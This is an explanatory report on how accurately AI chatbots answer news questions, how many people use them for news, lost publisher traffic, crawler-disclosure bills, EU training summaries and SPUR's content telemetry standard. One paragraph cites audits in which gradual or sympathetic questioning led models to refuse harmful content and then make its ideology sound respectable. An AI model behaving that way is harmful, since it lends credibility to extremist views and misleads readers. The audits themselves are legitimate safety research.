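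Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that it had used their models through a developer interface, which most people never see. OpenAI added that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images. This is an important weakness, because so many of the errors involved pictures. Google said that its consumer version of Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably available to the model, so its results don't show what users would have read while the claims were spreading.

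NewsGuard's yearly audits of ten leading chatbots found that they both repeated and corrected false claims more often in August 2025 than in August 2024. The Decoder reported that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. But the chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer, so the share of responses that either repeated the claim or declined the question fell from 49 to 35 per cent.

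*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 per cent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 per cent of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The 24 per cent rate is lower than the previous year's 35 per cent, but the 2026 audit covered only pro-China claims, so it doesn't establish a trend.

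A chatbot can also reject a falsehood and still mislead the reader. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes models that first refuse harmful content and then make the ideology behind it sound respectable through neutral-sounding explanations. The three audits found that gradual or sympathetic questioning could lead models to do this. The audits were mainly about safety guardrails and conspiracy theories, so their results don't belong in a comparison of how often chatbots get the news wrong.

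### The same question every day

Most of these tests asked each question once, so they don't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer on another day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact rated the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and what it calls civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

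Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a previously coherent answer.

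Mistakes about local rules can do real damage. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models on American elections, points out that voting procedures differ from state to state and often from county to county, and can change between elections. If an assistant gives the rule for the wrong county, a voter who follows it could lose their vote.

Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, users can easily check an answer by asking again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually does better on a second attempt if the user tells it to look at the evidence and sources.

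### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The 45 per cent from 2025 and the scores above 90 per cent from 2026 can both be true because they measure different things.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU study, May–June 2025 | A significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% of answers |
| EBU, same study | A significant accuracy issue | 20% of answers |
| Wilde and colleagues, May 2026 | At least one false claim | 29% of answers |
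| Wilde and colleagues, same answers | A false claim | 3% of claims |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | The wrong option out of five | 12% of questions |
| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | A wrong written answer to a question about one detail | 29–30% of questions |

(The figures for Wilde and colleagues are averages of the four models.)

The broadcasters judged whole answers, each of which could contain many errors, while Suzgun and colleagues judged one fact at a time. The broadcasters also failed answers for faults that a multiple-choice test can't detect, such as missing context. But they forgave minor inaccuracies, whereas in the 2026 tests a single wrong detail was enough to fail an answer.

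Language explains little of the difference, since leaving out Hindi would raise the average multiple-choice score by less than two points. Newer models probably explain more. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest model that Suzgun and colleagues tested, got 31 per cent of the questions wrong, twice as many as GPT-5. When the broadcasters tested the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, it ran on GPT-4o, a larger version of GPT-4o mini.

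The closest comparison of accuracy is between the 20 per cent of answers with significant accuracy issues in 2025 and the 29 or 30 per cent of written answers that were wrong in April 2026. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that assistants got worse, because the tests differed. The 2026 questions asked for small details of stories that were often only hours old. The broadcasters asked broad questions about major stories, and an assistant can answer a broad question well while leaving out any detail it couldn't find. The 2026 average also includes GPT-4o mini. These differences probably make the 2026 figure look worse, though nobody can say by how much. Other differences could have the opposite effect. For instance, the model had only one chance to make a mistake on each 2026 question, and AI models marked the answers instead of journalists.

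The NewsBench results point towards improvement. In 2025 the broadcasters' journalists found no factual inaccuracy in half of the answers, leaving aside direct quotes. In NewsBench, 71 per cent of answers had no false claim. Only ChatGPT and Gemini were in both tests. In 2025, 20 per cent of ChatGPT's answers had significant factual problems. In 2026, 9 per cent had a false claim of any size, which is good evidence of progress because the standard was stricter. Gemini had significant factual problems in 14 per cent of its answers in 2025 and a false claim of any size in 25 per cent in 2026. These figures don't show whether it got better or worse, because the 2026 figure also counts minor errors.

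However, the broadcasters tested the free assistants that most people see, while Wilde and colleagues used top models through developer interfaces and set them to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT's free users may not get answers as accurate. A fair test would also need fresh questions, since companies sometimes fix how their products respond to the ones that researchers publicise. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Even an unchanged chatbot can improve on an old question as new reporting and fact-checks appear online. That is why NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results.

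Sourcing problems made up the largest part of the 45 per cent, but the evidence on them is thinner. Gemini gave no direct source in 42 per cent of its answers in 2025. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash left out links in only 2 per cent of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 15 per cent, although the instructions explicitly asked for sources. Suzgun and colleagues didn't check whether each linked page supported the answer. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that did check this for Google's AI Overviews. About one in nine factual claims in the Overviews had no support in the cited sources, mostly because the claims had no citation.

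## Whether AI answers harm readers and newsrooms

AI answers could misinform readers, make people trust news outlets less, or reduce outlets' visits and income. Campaigners often mention these harms together, but one can happen without the others. For example, a false answer that names no outlet can mislead a reader without hurting any newsroom's reputation. All three depend on how many people get news from AI, which is hard to measure. Two surveys published in 2026 put the figure for Britain at 4 per cent and 21 per cent.

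### How many people use AI for news

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, runs two of the main surveys. Its yearly Digital News Report includes a chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, and *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), by the report's co-author Simon, gives the main results. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, runs a third survey, and its *News Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest results.

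| Survey | Who took part | What they said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Report | Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets | Used an AI chatbot for news in the past week | 10% |
| Generative AI and News Report | People in the six countries covered since 2024 | Used AI for news in the past week | 9% |
| Generative AI and News Report | People across the countries surveyed | Saw or used AI answers in search results in the past week | 57% |
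| Ofcom | 5,397 adults in the UK | Used AI tools for news in the past month | 21% |

The Digital News Report's figure for Britain was only 4 per cent, the lowest of any market, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Ofcom asked about a month instead of a week, which would raise its figure. It had also broadened the definition of "news" it gives people to include things they come across by chance, and it warns that its new approach raised reported consumption on every platform. "AI tools" may also cover more products than "chatbots", but that can't be the main reason for the gap, because 13 per cent of Ofcom's respondents had used one chatbot, ChatGPT, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). Many people probably ask ChatGPT about a news story now and then without thinking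 of it as a way they get news.

The Digital News Report found that use of AI for news doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain between 2025 and 2026 but didn't rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1 per cent of people worldwide called AI their main source of news.

In August 2026, 59 per cent of US adults said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45 per cent in 2025, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Eddy points out that people may just be noticing them more. Many of these summaries are not about the news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI Overviews for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for searches about the background to a story.

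### Misinformed readers

An AI answer misinforms someone only if it is wrong, the reader believes it, and nothing the reader sees later corrects it. The tests of 2025 and 2026 show that wrong answers are common enough to matter. Surveys suggest that most users trust what they read. Simon reports that 72 per cent of people who used AI for news trusted the answers.

The Digital News Report found a much lower figure, with 44 per cent of chatbot users trusting news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users and 20 per cent overall. These percentages imply that about one person in nine was a "user", which is close to the share who use chatbots for news, so the two surveys seem to describe the same kind of person. But the surveys covered different countries, and people may trust the answers they got themselves more than they trust "news from chatbots" in general.

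People use AI more because it's quick and easy than because they trust it. In the nine-country survey, 64 per cent chose a faster and easier answer as a reason, and only 21 per cent said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Someone who uses an assistant because it's quick may know that it makes mistakes but probably won't spend time looking for them.

Most of these people also get news elsewhere. Chatbot users are keener on news than average. The Digital News Report classes 38 per cent of them as "news lovers", compared with 22 per cent of all respondents. Ofcom found that only 5 per cent of British adults get news solely through online intermediaries, which include social media, search engines and AI. A reader whose assistant names the wrong pope will soon learn the right name from other news. But someone could easily read the papers for a week without discovering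 ChatGPT's mistake about climate change and extreme weather, because few other reports would mention the same numbers.

People also use chatbots in ways that the accuracy tests mostly ignored. The most common use, reported by 42 per cent of users, is asking a follow-up question. The BBC/EBU study rated only first answers, so it did not test whether a second question exposes an error or builds on it. Thirty-three per cent of users ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. A mistake there could do more harm than a wrong fact, since it might put someone off an accurate outlet or send them to an unreliable one.

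None of these surveys checked what people knew after reading an AI answer. To show harm, researchers would also have to compare those people with similar people who got their information elsewhere. The alternative to an assistant is often search results or a social media post, and chatbots did better than search engines in NPR's test of foreign propaganda. So an assistant can get a lot wrong and still leave some users better informed than they would have been without it.

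### Blame for other people's errors

The campaigners' best-known evidence on trust is a 2025 survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which found that 42 per cent of British adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News* also reports that 35 per cent instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Only 23 per cent said that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name when the AI had caused the error. The gap suggests that many people don't have a firm view and that the wording of the question matters.

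These are people's predictions about themselves, and they were imagining an error they knew about. Someone reading a real AI answer usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. An error will also rarely do both kinds of harm to the same person, because only readers who spot it have a reason to blame the outlet, and they haven't been misinformed. The exception is an error about the outlet itself. Someone who believed Gemini's claim that SVT had criticised Viktor Orbán would be misinformed and might also decide that SVT was biased.

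An experiment could measure the effect more directly. Researchers could show some people a faulty answer that names an outlet, show others the same answer without the name, and ask everyone to rate the outlet. Better still, they could track who visited the outlet over the following weeks. The BBC and Ipsos figures are a good reason to run such an experiment but can't replace it.

In another survey, Ipsos examined how trust in AI answers varies with trust in the sources they cite. It questioned 1,000 people in the UK for a study that the AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, launched in July 2026. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent trusted an AI answer when it cited a source they completely trusted, compared with about 25 per cent for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10 per cent for one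 they completely distrusted.

Publishers want to show that their names are valuable to AI companies, so the AOP had an interest in this result. The figures are also self-reported. Some people may trust or distrust everything, but the 80-point gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it. If the result holds up, bad attribution is more dangerous for readers, because a respected outlet's name makes a false claim more convincing.

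There is little sign so far that AI answers have affected overall trust in news. Advanced Television reported that the organisers of the Geneva event in July 2026 contrasted falling trust in news with the rising use of chatbots. Trust had fallen to 37 per cent, the lowest since the Digital News Report began measuring it in 2015. The University of Oxford says it fell in 29 of 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

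But trust in news was falling long before there were chatbots. Nielsen, in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI*, describes research with Richard Fletcher on 115 countries, which found that trust began falling in the 1980s and fell faster as digital technology spread. Even in the 1980s, fewer than half of people across these countries trusted the news. Recent changes don't match the growth of chatbots very well either. The Online Citizen reports that worry about false or misleading information rose by at least four points in every Western European market in 2026, including Britain, France and Germany, where the use of chatbots for news didn't grow. Something other than growing chatbot use must have worried people in those three countries, though AI could still have played a part through fake videos or search summaries.

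Newsrooms can also lose readers' trust through their own use of AI. In May 2026, Nielsen recalled that the *New York Times* had recently attributed a remark to the leader of Canada's opposition that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. The tool had presented the summary to the journalist as a quotation. This is much the same error as the invented quotations in Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham bin strike, except that the newspaper published it. Readers who hear of such cases may grow warier of both AI and newspapers, and a survey would have trouble separating the two effects.

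### Lost visits and income

There is better evidence that publishers lose visits, because website owners can count visits. Nielsen gives figures from late 2025 for 2,576 sites that use Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic.

| Where the visits came from | Visits | Average per site |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 6 billion | About 2.3 million |
| Facebook | About 1 billion | About 390,000 |
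| ChatGPT | 4.6 million | About 1,800 |
| Perplexity | 449,422 | About 170 |

Google sent the sites about 1,300 times as many visits as ChatGPT did, so a 0.1 per cent fall in visits from Google would lose them more than ChatGPT sent in total. Assistants are therefore nowhere near making up for any serious loss of search traffic. Publishers are partly responsible for the low numbers, since Nielsen cites a finding that 71 per cent of top news sites block retrieval crawlers. But even if they let the crawlers in, visits from ChatGPT would have to grow many times over before most publishers noticed.

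It is harder to say how much search traffic AI has taken. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports the AOP's study, which found that referrals to premium British publishers fell by an average of 7.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, and that an AI Overview makes people 18 per cent less likely to click through to a source. If Overviews caused the whole decline, they would have had to appear on about 39 per cent of the searches that lead people to these publishers (7.1 ÷ 18). That might be realistic for recipes or health advice, but it seems high for breaking news, where Google often doesn't show Overviews. This is only a rough check, because the 7.1 per cent covers referrals in general and the losses varied widely by subject.

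Reeves also warns that Google search traffic to British publishers could halve by the end of 2027. For that to happen, search traffic would have to fall considerably faster than referrals did in early 2025. At that earlier rate, 7.1 per cent every six months, it would fall by only about 36 per cent between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027.

AI can reduce search traffic through overviews, and also by replacing searches. People who use AI for information told the Reuters Institute's researchers that they now use both search engines and news less, and that their use of search had fallen more. A study that looks only at how people behave on a results page would miss the clicks lost when people don't search at all.

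Other changes are hurting publishers' sites at the same time. In 2026 social media and video networks overtook news organisations' own sites and apps as a way of getting online news, by 54 to 51 per cent across 48 markets, the Reuters Institute found. British adults spend an average of 72 minutes a day on news, according to Ofcom, but only eight of those minutes on publishers' websites and 26 on online intermediaries, mostly services that existed long before ChatGPT. Comparing France with its neighbours could isolate the effect of Overviews, because in March 2026 it was the only market in the Digital News Report's survey where Google hadn't introduced them. If French publishers had lost as much search traffic as those in neighbouring countries, Overviews would probably not be the cause.

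### How often people click

The Digital News Report also asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, about 44 per cent (4 ÷ 9) said they always or often click, or between 37 and 53 per cent allowing for rounding. In Britain, 1 per cent of all respondents clicked regularly and 4 per cent used chatbots for news, so the share was probably closer to a quarter.

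The AOP's survey found similar results in Britain, where 26 per cent of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode, which is also a chat-style product. This suggests that a chat format doesn't have to discourage clicking, and how a company displays its links may matter just as much.

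All of these are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. The small number of visits from ChatGPT in the Chartbeat data suggests that people click less than they say. But publishers can't calculate a click rate from visits alone, because they don't know how many answers linked to them.

Of the people who click a link from a chatbot, 51 per cent want more detail, compared with about 60 per cent of those who click from search or social media. The chatbot users are more likely to want to verify the news or find out about the source. Good links may therefore protect readers from errors even if they bring in few visitors.

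Lost visits also cost some outlets more than others. Newspapers and magazines can lose advertising and subscriptions quickly. A broadcaster funded by a licence fee loses little or nothing at first, though it may struggle to justify the fee later if people stop noticing where their news comes from. The traffic figures above don't measure income, and a reader who would have glanced at one article and left would have earned the publisher little.

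### People who might gain

Reeves argues that publishers suffer when people accept AI answers as "good enough". That's true, but it also means the answers are useful to people. In the Digital News Report, 36 per cent of chatbot users said they used chatbots to summarise complicated stories, 35 per cent to compile stories from different outlets, and 33 per cent to translate news into their preferred language. Translation is the clearest case of readers gaining without publishers losing, because someone who can't read Japanese wouldn't have read the article in a Japanese newspaper.

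Assistants might also bring news to people who would otherwise ignore it. There isn't much evidence of this yet. Among people who are extremely interested in news, 19 per cent use assistants to get it, compared with only 7 per cent of those who aren't very interested. Some of that 7 per cent may be reading news they would otherwise have skipped, but the survey can't show how many.

Social media has helped some outlets reach more young people. Ofcom found that BBC News reaches 66 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 through the BBC's own services, and 73 per cent when social media and video platforms are included. A BBC clip on YouTube is the BBC's own work and carries its name, but a young person who gets the same facts from an assistant may never learn that the BBC reported them.

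## How the use of news could be made visible

In its fifth principle, the campaign asks AI companies to be transparent, but it doesn't list what they should disclose. Publishers and readers want to know different things, and no single party has all the data. Each of the five disclosures below could happen without the others.

| What someone would disclose | Who holds the data | Who would receive it | What they could check |
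|---|---|---|---|
| Which crawler visited a site, and why | The publisher sees the request, but only the operator knows who sent it and for what purpose | The publisher | Whether a company respects an opt-out |
| Which articles went into training | The AI company | Publishers, and perhaps the public | Whether a model learned from an outlet's work |
| Which articles an assistant retrieved for an answer | The AI company, or the search company that runs its index | The publisher of each article | How often an assistant uses an outlet, with or without credit |
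| Which sources the assistant shows | The AI company | The user, and the publisher of each source | Whether the source supports the answer |
| How often answers are wrong, by language and market | The AI company, if it runs the tests | Everyone | Whether to rely on the assistant in their own language |

### Crawlers that hide their identity

Whoever runs a crawler chooses the name it leaves in a publisher's logs, so a program that doesn't belong to OpenAI can use the name OAI-SearchBot. Publishers can detect this by checking whether the request came from one of the internet addresses that OpenAI lists for its crawlers. A crawler that uses the name of an ordinary browser is harder to detect, because its visits look like a reader's.

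A bill before the British Parliament would ban this kind of disguise. The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would make bots that visit UK websites declare who operates them, how to contact the operator, and what they will use the content for, such as search indexing or AI training. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, proposed the bill in June 2026 with the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers. In October the bosses of eight national newspapers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, as Tobitt reports in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (2026). Their letter, which some technology executives also signed, said that "unidentifiable bots are taking valuable content".

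The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 16 October. The government had not backed it by then, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government help. Burnham could introduce a similar bill himself. Publishers want the same in the United States, where about 300 urged Congress in September to ban stealth AI bots, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*.

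The statement of purpose may be the most useful part of the British bill, since logs can't show why a crawler visited a page. But a page collected for a search index can later end up in a training set. The stated purpose can also be ambiguous. In October the European Publishers Council complained that Meta had removed the word "train" from its crawling terms without ruling out training, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*.

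AI companies can also get articles from services such as Exa and Parallel instead of sending their own crawlers. A publisher might see the service's name in its logs, but not the names of the service's customers. A law that only required crawlers to identify themselves wouldn't show publishers which AI companies were getting their articles this way.

### What the EU makes companies reveal about training

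AI companies know which pages they trained a model on, and the European Union's AI Act makes them disclose a little of this. Since 2 August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content. (General-purpose models are those that can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini.)

The summary follows a template from the European Commission. A company must name the large public datasets it used, and say whether it trained on licensed material, its users' data or text generated by other models. It gives the total amount of text only as a range. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), a 10,000-fold difference.

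For pages it collected itself, the company names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a model's training data included the earthquake report from the first section. The broadcaster could learn from the summary that the company had collected pages from the broadcaster's site during a period that included the day of the report, but not whether the company took that article or whether filtering later removed it. A large broadcaster's site would probably be on the list of domains, but a small local newspaper's might not be, even if the company had collected pages from it.

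The lack of detail is deliberate. The Act's introductory text says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The lawmakers wanted to give copyright holders enough information to exercise their rights while protecting trade secrets. A list of individual articles would also be impractical to read, since it could contain billions of addresses, many for pages that have since moved or disappeared. Publishers could search such a list for their own domains instead of reading it, but the template doesn't require a search tool.

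For the first year the Commission couldn't enforce the duty. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The summary covers only training, so it would leave out every time an assistant looked up the broadcaster's article, even if that happened a million times a day.

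### SPUR's standard for retrieval

The media journalist Ulrike Langer points out that publishers' logs don't record the answers AI assistants write from stored copies, so a single logged request can represent a thousand uses. SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition of news publishers, wants AI companies to report these unrecorded uses.

The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News and the *Telegraph* founded SPUR early in 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) puts the total at 76. Radio France is also a member. Press Gazette's *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* reports that founding members pay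 higher fees and sit on the board. SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* says it is "not a collective licensing organisation", so its members still make their own deals with AI companies.

SPUR published a draft of its Content Telemetry Standard in June and version 1.0 on 2 October. The standard is a common format in which an AI company would report what it did with an article. It has five events:

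- **Retrieved:** the system obtains the article, either from the publisher's site or from a stored copy.
- **Grounded:** the system gives the article's text to the model as material for an answer.
- **Cited:** the answer refers to the article.
- **Presented:** the user sees a link to the article or an excerpt from it. (The draft called this "displayed".)
- **Engaged:** the user does something with it, such as clicking the link or copying the text.

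An assistant can retrieve an article without using it. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* gives the example of a system that fetches 30 articles but loads only three into the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes. All 30 would produce a retrieval record, but only those three would produce a grounding record. The answer might cite one of the three, or none. Publishers care a great deal about grounding because it includes uses for which they get no credit.

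Grounding is weaker evidence of use than it sounds, though. SPUR's announcement, which Sweeting quotes, describes grounded content as "the underlying evidence or reference for an AI answer". A system can easily record that it loaded a text, but the model may not use that text in its answer. Copilot, for instance, named Francis as pope even though it had found the news of his death. A grounding record would have credited the page reporting his death, even though the answer contradicted it.

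### One article through the records

OpenAttribution, a non-profit standards body, has published sample records. Its draft and SPUR's build on the same technical format, though SPUR has since revised its draft, notably to cover images, video and audio. The samples show roughly what records the earthquake report might generate. Suppose a crawler collects the report at nine in the morning, and at eight that evening somebody asks an assistant how many people died.

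| Time | Event | Who reports it | What the record says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Retrieved | The broadcaster's server | Page address, time and the crawler's name |
| 20:00:00 | Retrieved | The AI company | Page address and time |
| 20:00:01 | Grounded | The AI company | 600 tokens loaded from a stored copy |
| 20:00:05 | Cited | The AI company | A paraphrase, given as the answer's main source |
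| 20:00:06 | Presented | The AI company | A card with a link appeared on the screen |
| 20:01:30 | Engaged | The AI company | The user clicked the link |

The broadcaster changed the toll from 1,000 to 1,600 during the day. It could see from the grounding record that the assistant had used a stored copy, and from its own log that a crawler had last visited at nine. Because the sample records don't give the date of the copy, the broadcaster would have to put these two facts together to guess that the user might have read the old figure.

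The records would be more useful over many answers. Suppose the assistant uses the copy in 1,000 answers, cites the broadcaster in 400 of them and sends it 20 visitors. Today the broadcaster would see only one crawler request and 20 visits. With the records, it would also know that 600 answers had used its reporting without credit and that 5 per cent of the answers citing it had led to a visit (20 ÷ 400).

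The records wouldn't show whether an answer was right. A paraphrase might drop the words "at least", for example, and the broadcaster would need to see the answer to find out. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* describes four levels of detail, from "full", which includes the user's question and the answer, to "minimal", which shows only which content was involved. The sample licence terms in SPUR's draft specify "minimal". This protects users, but the broadcaster would still learn of a misquotation only if somebody happened to notice it.

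OpenAttribution's system would also not show an outlet when an assistant used a copy of its article on another site, because an outlet can look up records only for web domains it has proved it owns. If an assistant used one of the reposted versions of the Vatican News article, the record would go to the site that reposted it. Wrong links would also send records to the wrong outlet. When Gemini relied on a Radio France segment but linked to the *Telegraph*, the citation record would presumably have gone to the *Telegraph*, and Radio France would have received a grounding record at most.

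### Whether publishers could trust the records

A publisher can check a retrieval record against its own server logs when the system fetches the live page. Langer writes that no independent party observes the other four events, so the publisher would have to take the company's word for them. The company would also have a reason to undercount if it paid by use. The June draft acknowledged that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who had sent a record, not that the record was true or that the company had sent every record.

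This is a serious weakness, but publishers could check some of the records. They can count clicks themselves, because each click on a link brings a visitor to their site. To check citations, an outlet could ask an assistant 100 questions, count the answers that cite it and see whether the matching records arrive. If it counted 60 citations and received 50 records, it would have good reason to complain. Grounding is harder to test because nobody outside the company can see what the model was given.

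David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, told Langer that publishers should write audit rights into their licences and let intermediaries do the audits. He compared this to online advertising, where fraud was widespread until independent verification became routine. SPUR planned a technical committee meeting on "auditing and evidencing" for 15 October, nearly two weeks after publishing the standard.

### Whether AI companies have adopted it

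*SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that no AI company had committed to the standard when SPUR published it. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed by early October. Google said only that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and similar groups. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, said OpenAI was aware of the standard but had not commented on it.

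Some smaller companies that sit between publishers and AI developers, including TollBit and Redpine, have told SPUR that they plan to build the standard into their products. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* reports that Microsoft attended a feedback session in London. Springer said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had started to offer their own usage reporting. This could give publishers some of the same information, but each company would decide what to count, so publishers would have trouble comparing the results.

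SPUR would make companies report mainly through licences. Its draft explains that a publisher can't force an AI system to send records by posting a file on its website, but can make reporting a condition of a licence. That would work for companies that want a licence, but a company that scrapes without permission would report nothing, so the uses publishers most object to would stay hidden.

The draft also let a company count as "Compliant" at the lowest of three levels of reporting, which covers only retrieval. The company would have to send each record as the event happened, to a destination the publisher chose, but a publisher that also wanted reports on grounding or citations would have to require them in the licence.

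Buttle expects that companies that refuse to report will eventually lose access to the best content. Sweeting is more doubtful, and compares SPUR's plan with the DVD. Film studios controlled the licence for the discs' copy protection, so anyone who wanted to sell a player had to accept the studios' terms. But the studios helped develop the DVD from the start, whereas AI companies built their products before publishers had a standard to offer. Publishers also can't withhold their work as completely as a studio could, because AI companies can often find the same facts elsewhere, as Claude and GPT-5 did with BBC stories.

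Not all publishers are convinced either. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of *Le Monde*, already has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. At a WAN-IFRA congress in June, he asked why he should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". Buttle replied that such deals give only "the illusion of control", and that publishers can have deals and also join a coalition, as the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* do.

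Governments could require AI companies to report how they use news where licences can't. Rijo reports that in late October seven publishers' associations from Europe and Canada asked the EU and Canadian governments for tools that would let publishers see how AI companies use their work, and backed SPUR's standard. But their statement didn't propose any legal text.

### What readers can see

None of SPUR's records would go to the person reading the answer, who usually gets only a list of links. An assistant could put the sentence it relied on next to each claim, which would have let a reader spot that Perplexity had reworded Sharon Graham's quotation. It could give the date of each source, which might have alerted a reader that Copilot's latest news on Scottish independence came from 2022. It could also say when it hadn't searched and was answering from training. AI companies already have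 most of this information when they produce the answer, so the obstacle is mainly design. Long excerpts would clutter the answer and might give readers even less reason to visit the publisher.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require any of this. Its Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2026, covers those who use AI to publish, not the sources assistants use. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper whose editors check AI-written articles needn't label them.

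The public training summary describes what went into a model, and an Article 50(4) label describes how a particular text was produced. Neither would show a ChatGPT user which outlet a claim came from. The AI company has to provide the summary, while the campaign's own members may have to provide the labels. The EBU's complaint in June about "over-labelling" concerned the guidelines for this part of the Act, though it was mostly about the rule on deepfakes.

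### Error rates by language and market

If AI companies tested their assistants on the same news questions in many languages and published the results, a Hindi speaker could find out whether an assistant is worse in Hindi than in English, and a voter in Wales could see how often it mistakenly gives the rules for England. SPUR's standard has no event for errors, so it can't supply these figures.

A company would need fairly large tests for this. Suppose its assistant makes significant errors in 20 per cent of answers in one language and 10 per cent in another, and it tests *n* answers in each. The margin of error on the difference would be about

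1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/*n* + 0.1 × 0.9/*n*) = 0.98/√*n*

With 400 answers per language, the margin of error is about 5 points, small enough to show that the gap is real. Covering the EU's 24 official languages would take 9,600 answers, about three times as many as the BBC and EBU's journalists rated. Having human experts rate them all would be expensive, but a company could use AI judges for most and have journalists check a sample.

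A company could also advertise an accurate but flattering measure, such as the share of claims that were false, and leave out the share of answers containing a false claim, which was nearly ten times as high for Claude in the NewsBench test. Published results would therefore need to give both figures, along with the share of questions the assistant declined to answer and the version the company tested.

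### Trade secrets, cost and privacy

AI companies can argue that their choice of training text is a trade secret. The mixture of sources affects a model's quality, and a rival could copy it from a full public list. This is a good argument against publishing the whole list, but a weaker one against telling a publisher which of its own articles are on it. A company could answer such requests without revealing how much weight it gave to news, or let an independent auditor inspect the data in confidence. The 80 members of SPUR could pool their answers, but they would mostly learn that AI companies had trained on a lot of news, which they already assume. Companies may also keep quiet because a list of articles would help anyone who wanted to sue them.

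Another worry is that if retrieval records show a publisher which of its articles an assistant fetched and which it then used, the publisher might work out how the assistant chooses and write to suit it. Website owners have spent decades gaming search engines with pages that people don't enjoy reading, and some would do the same to assistants. Jon Slade, chief executive of the *Financial Times*, presents this feedback as a benefit, saying in Tobitt's *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content* (2026) that publishers "produce better work" when they know what interests an audience.

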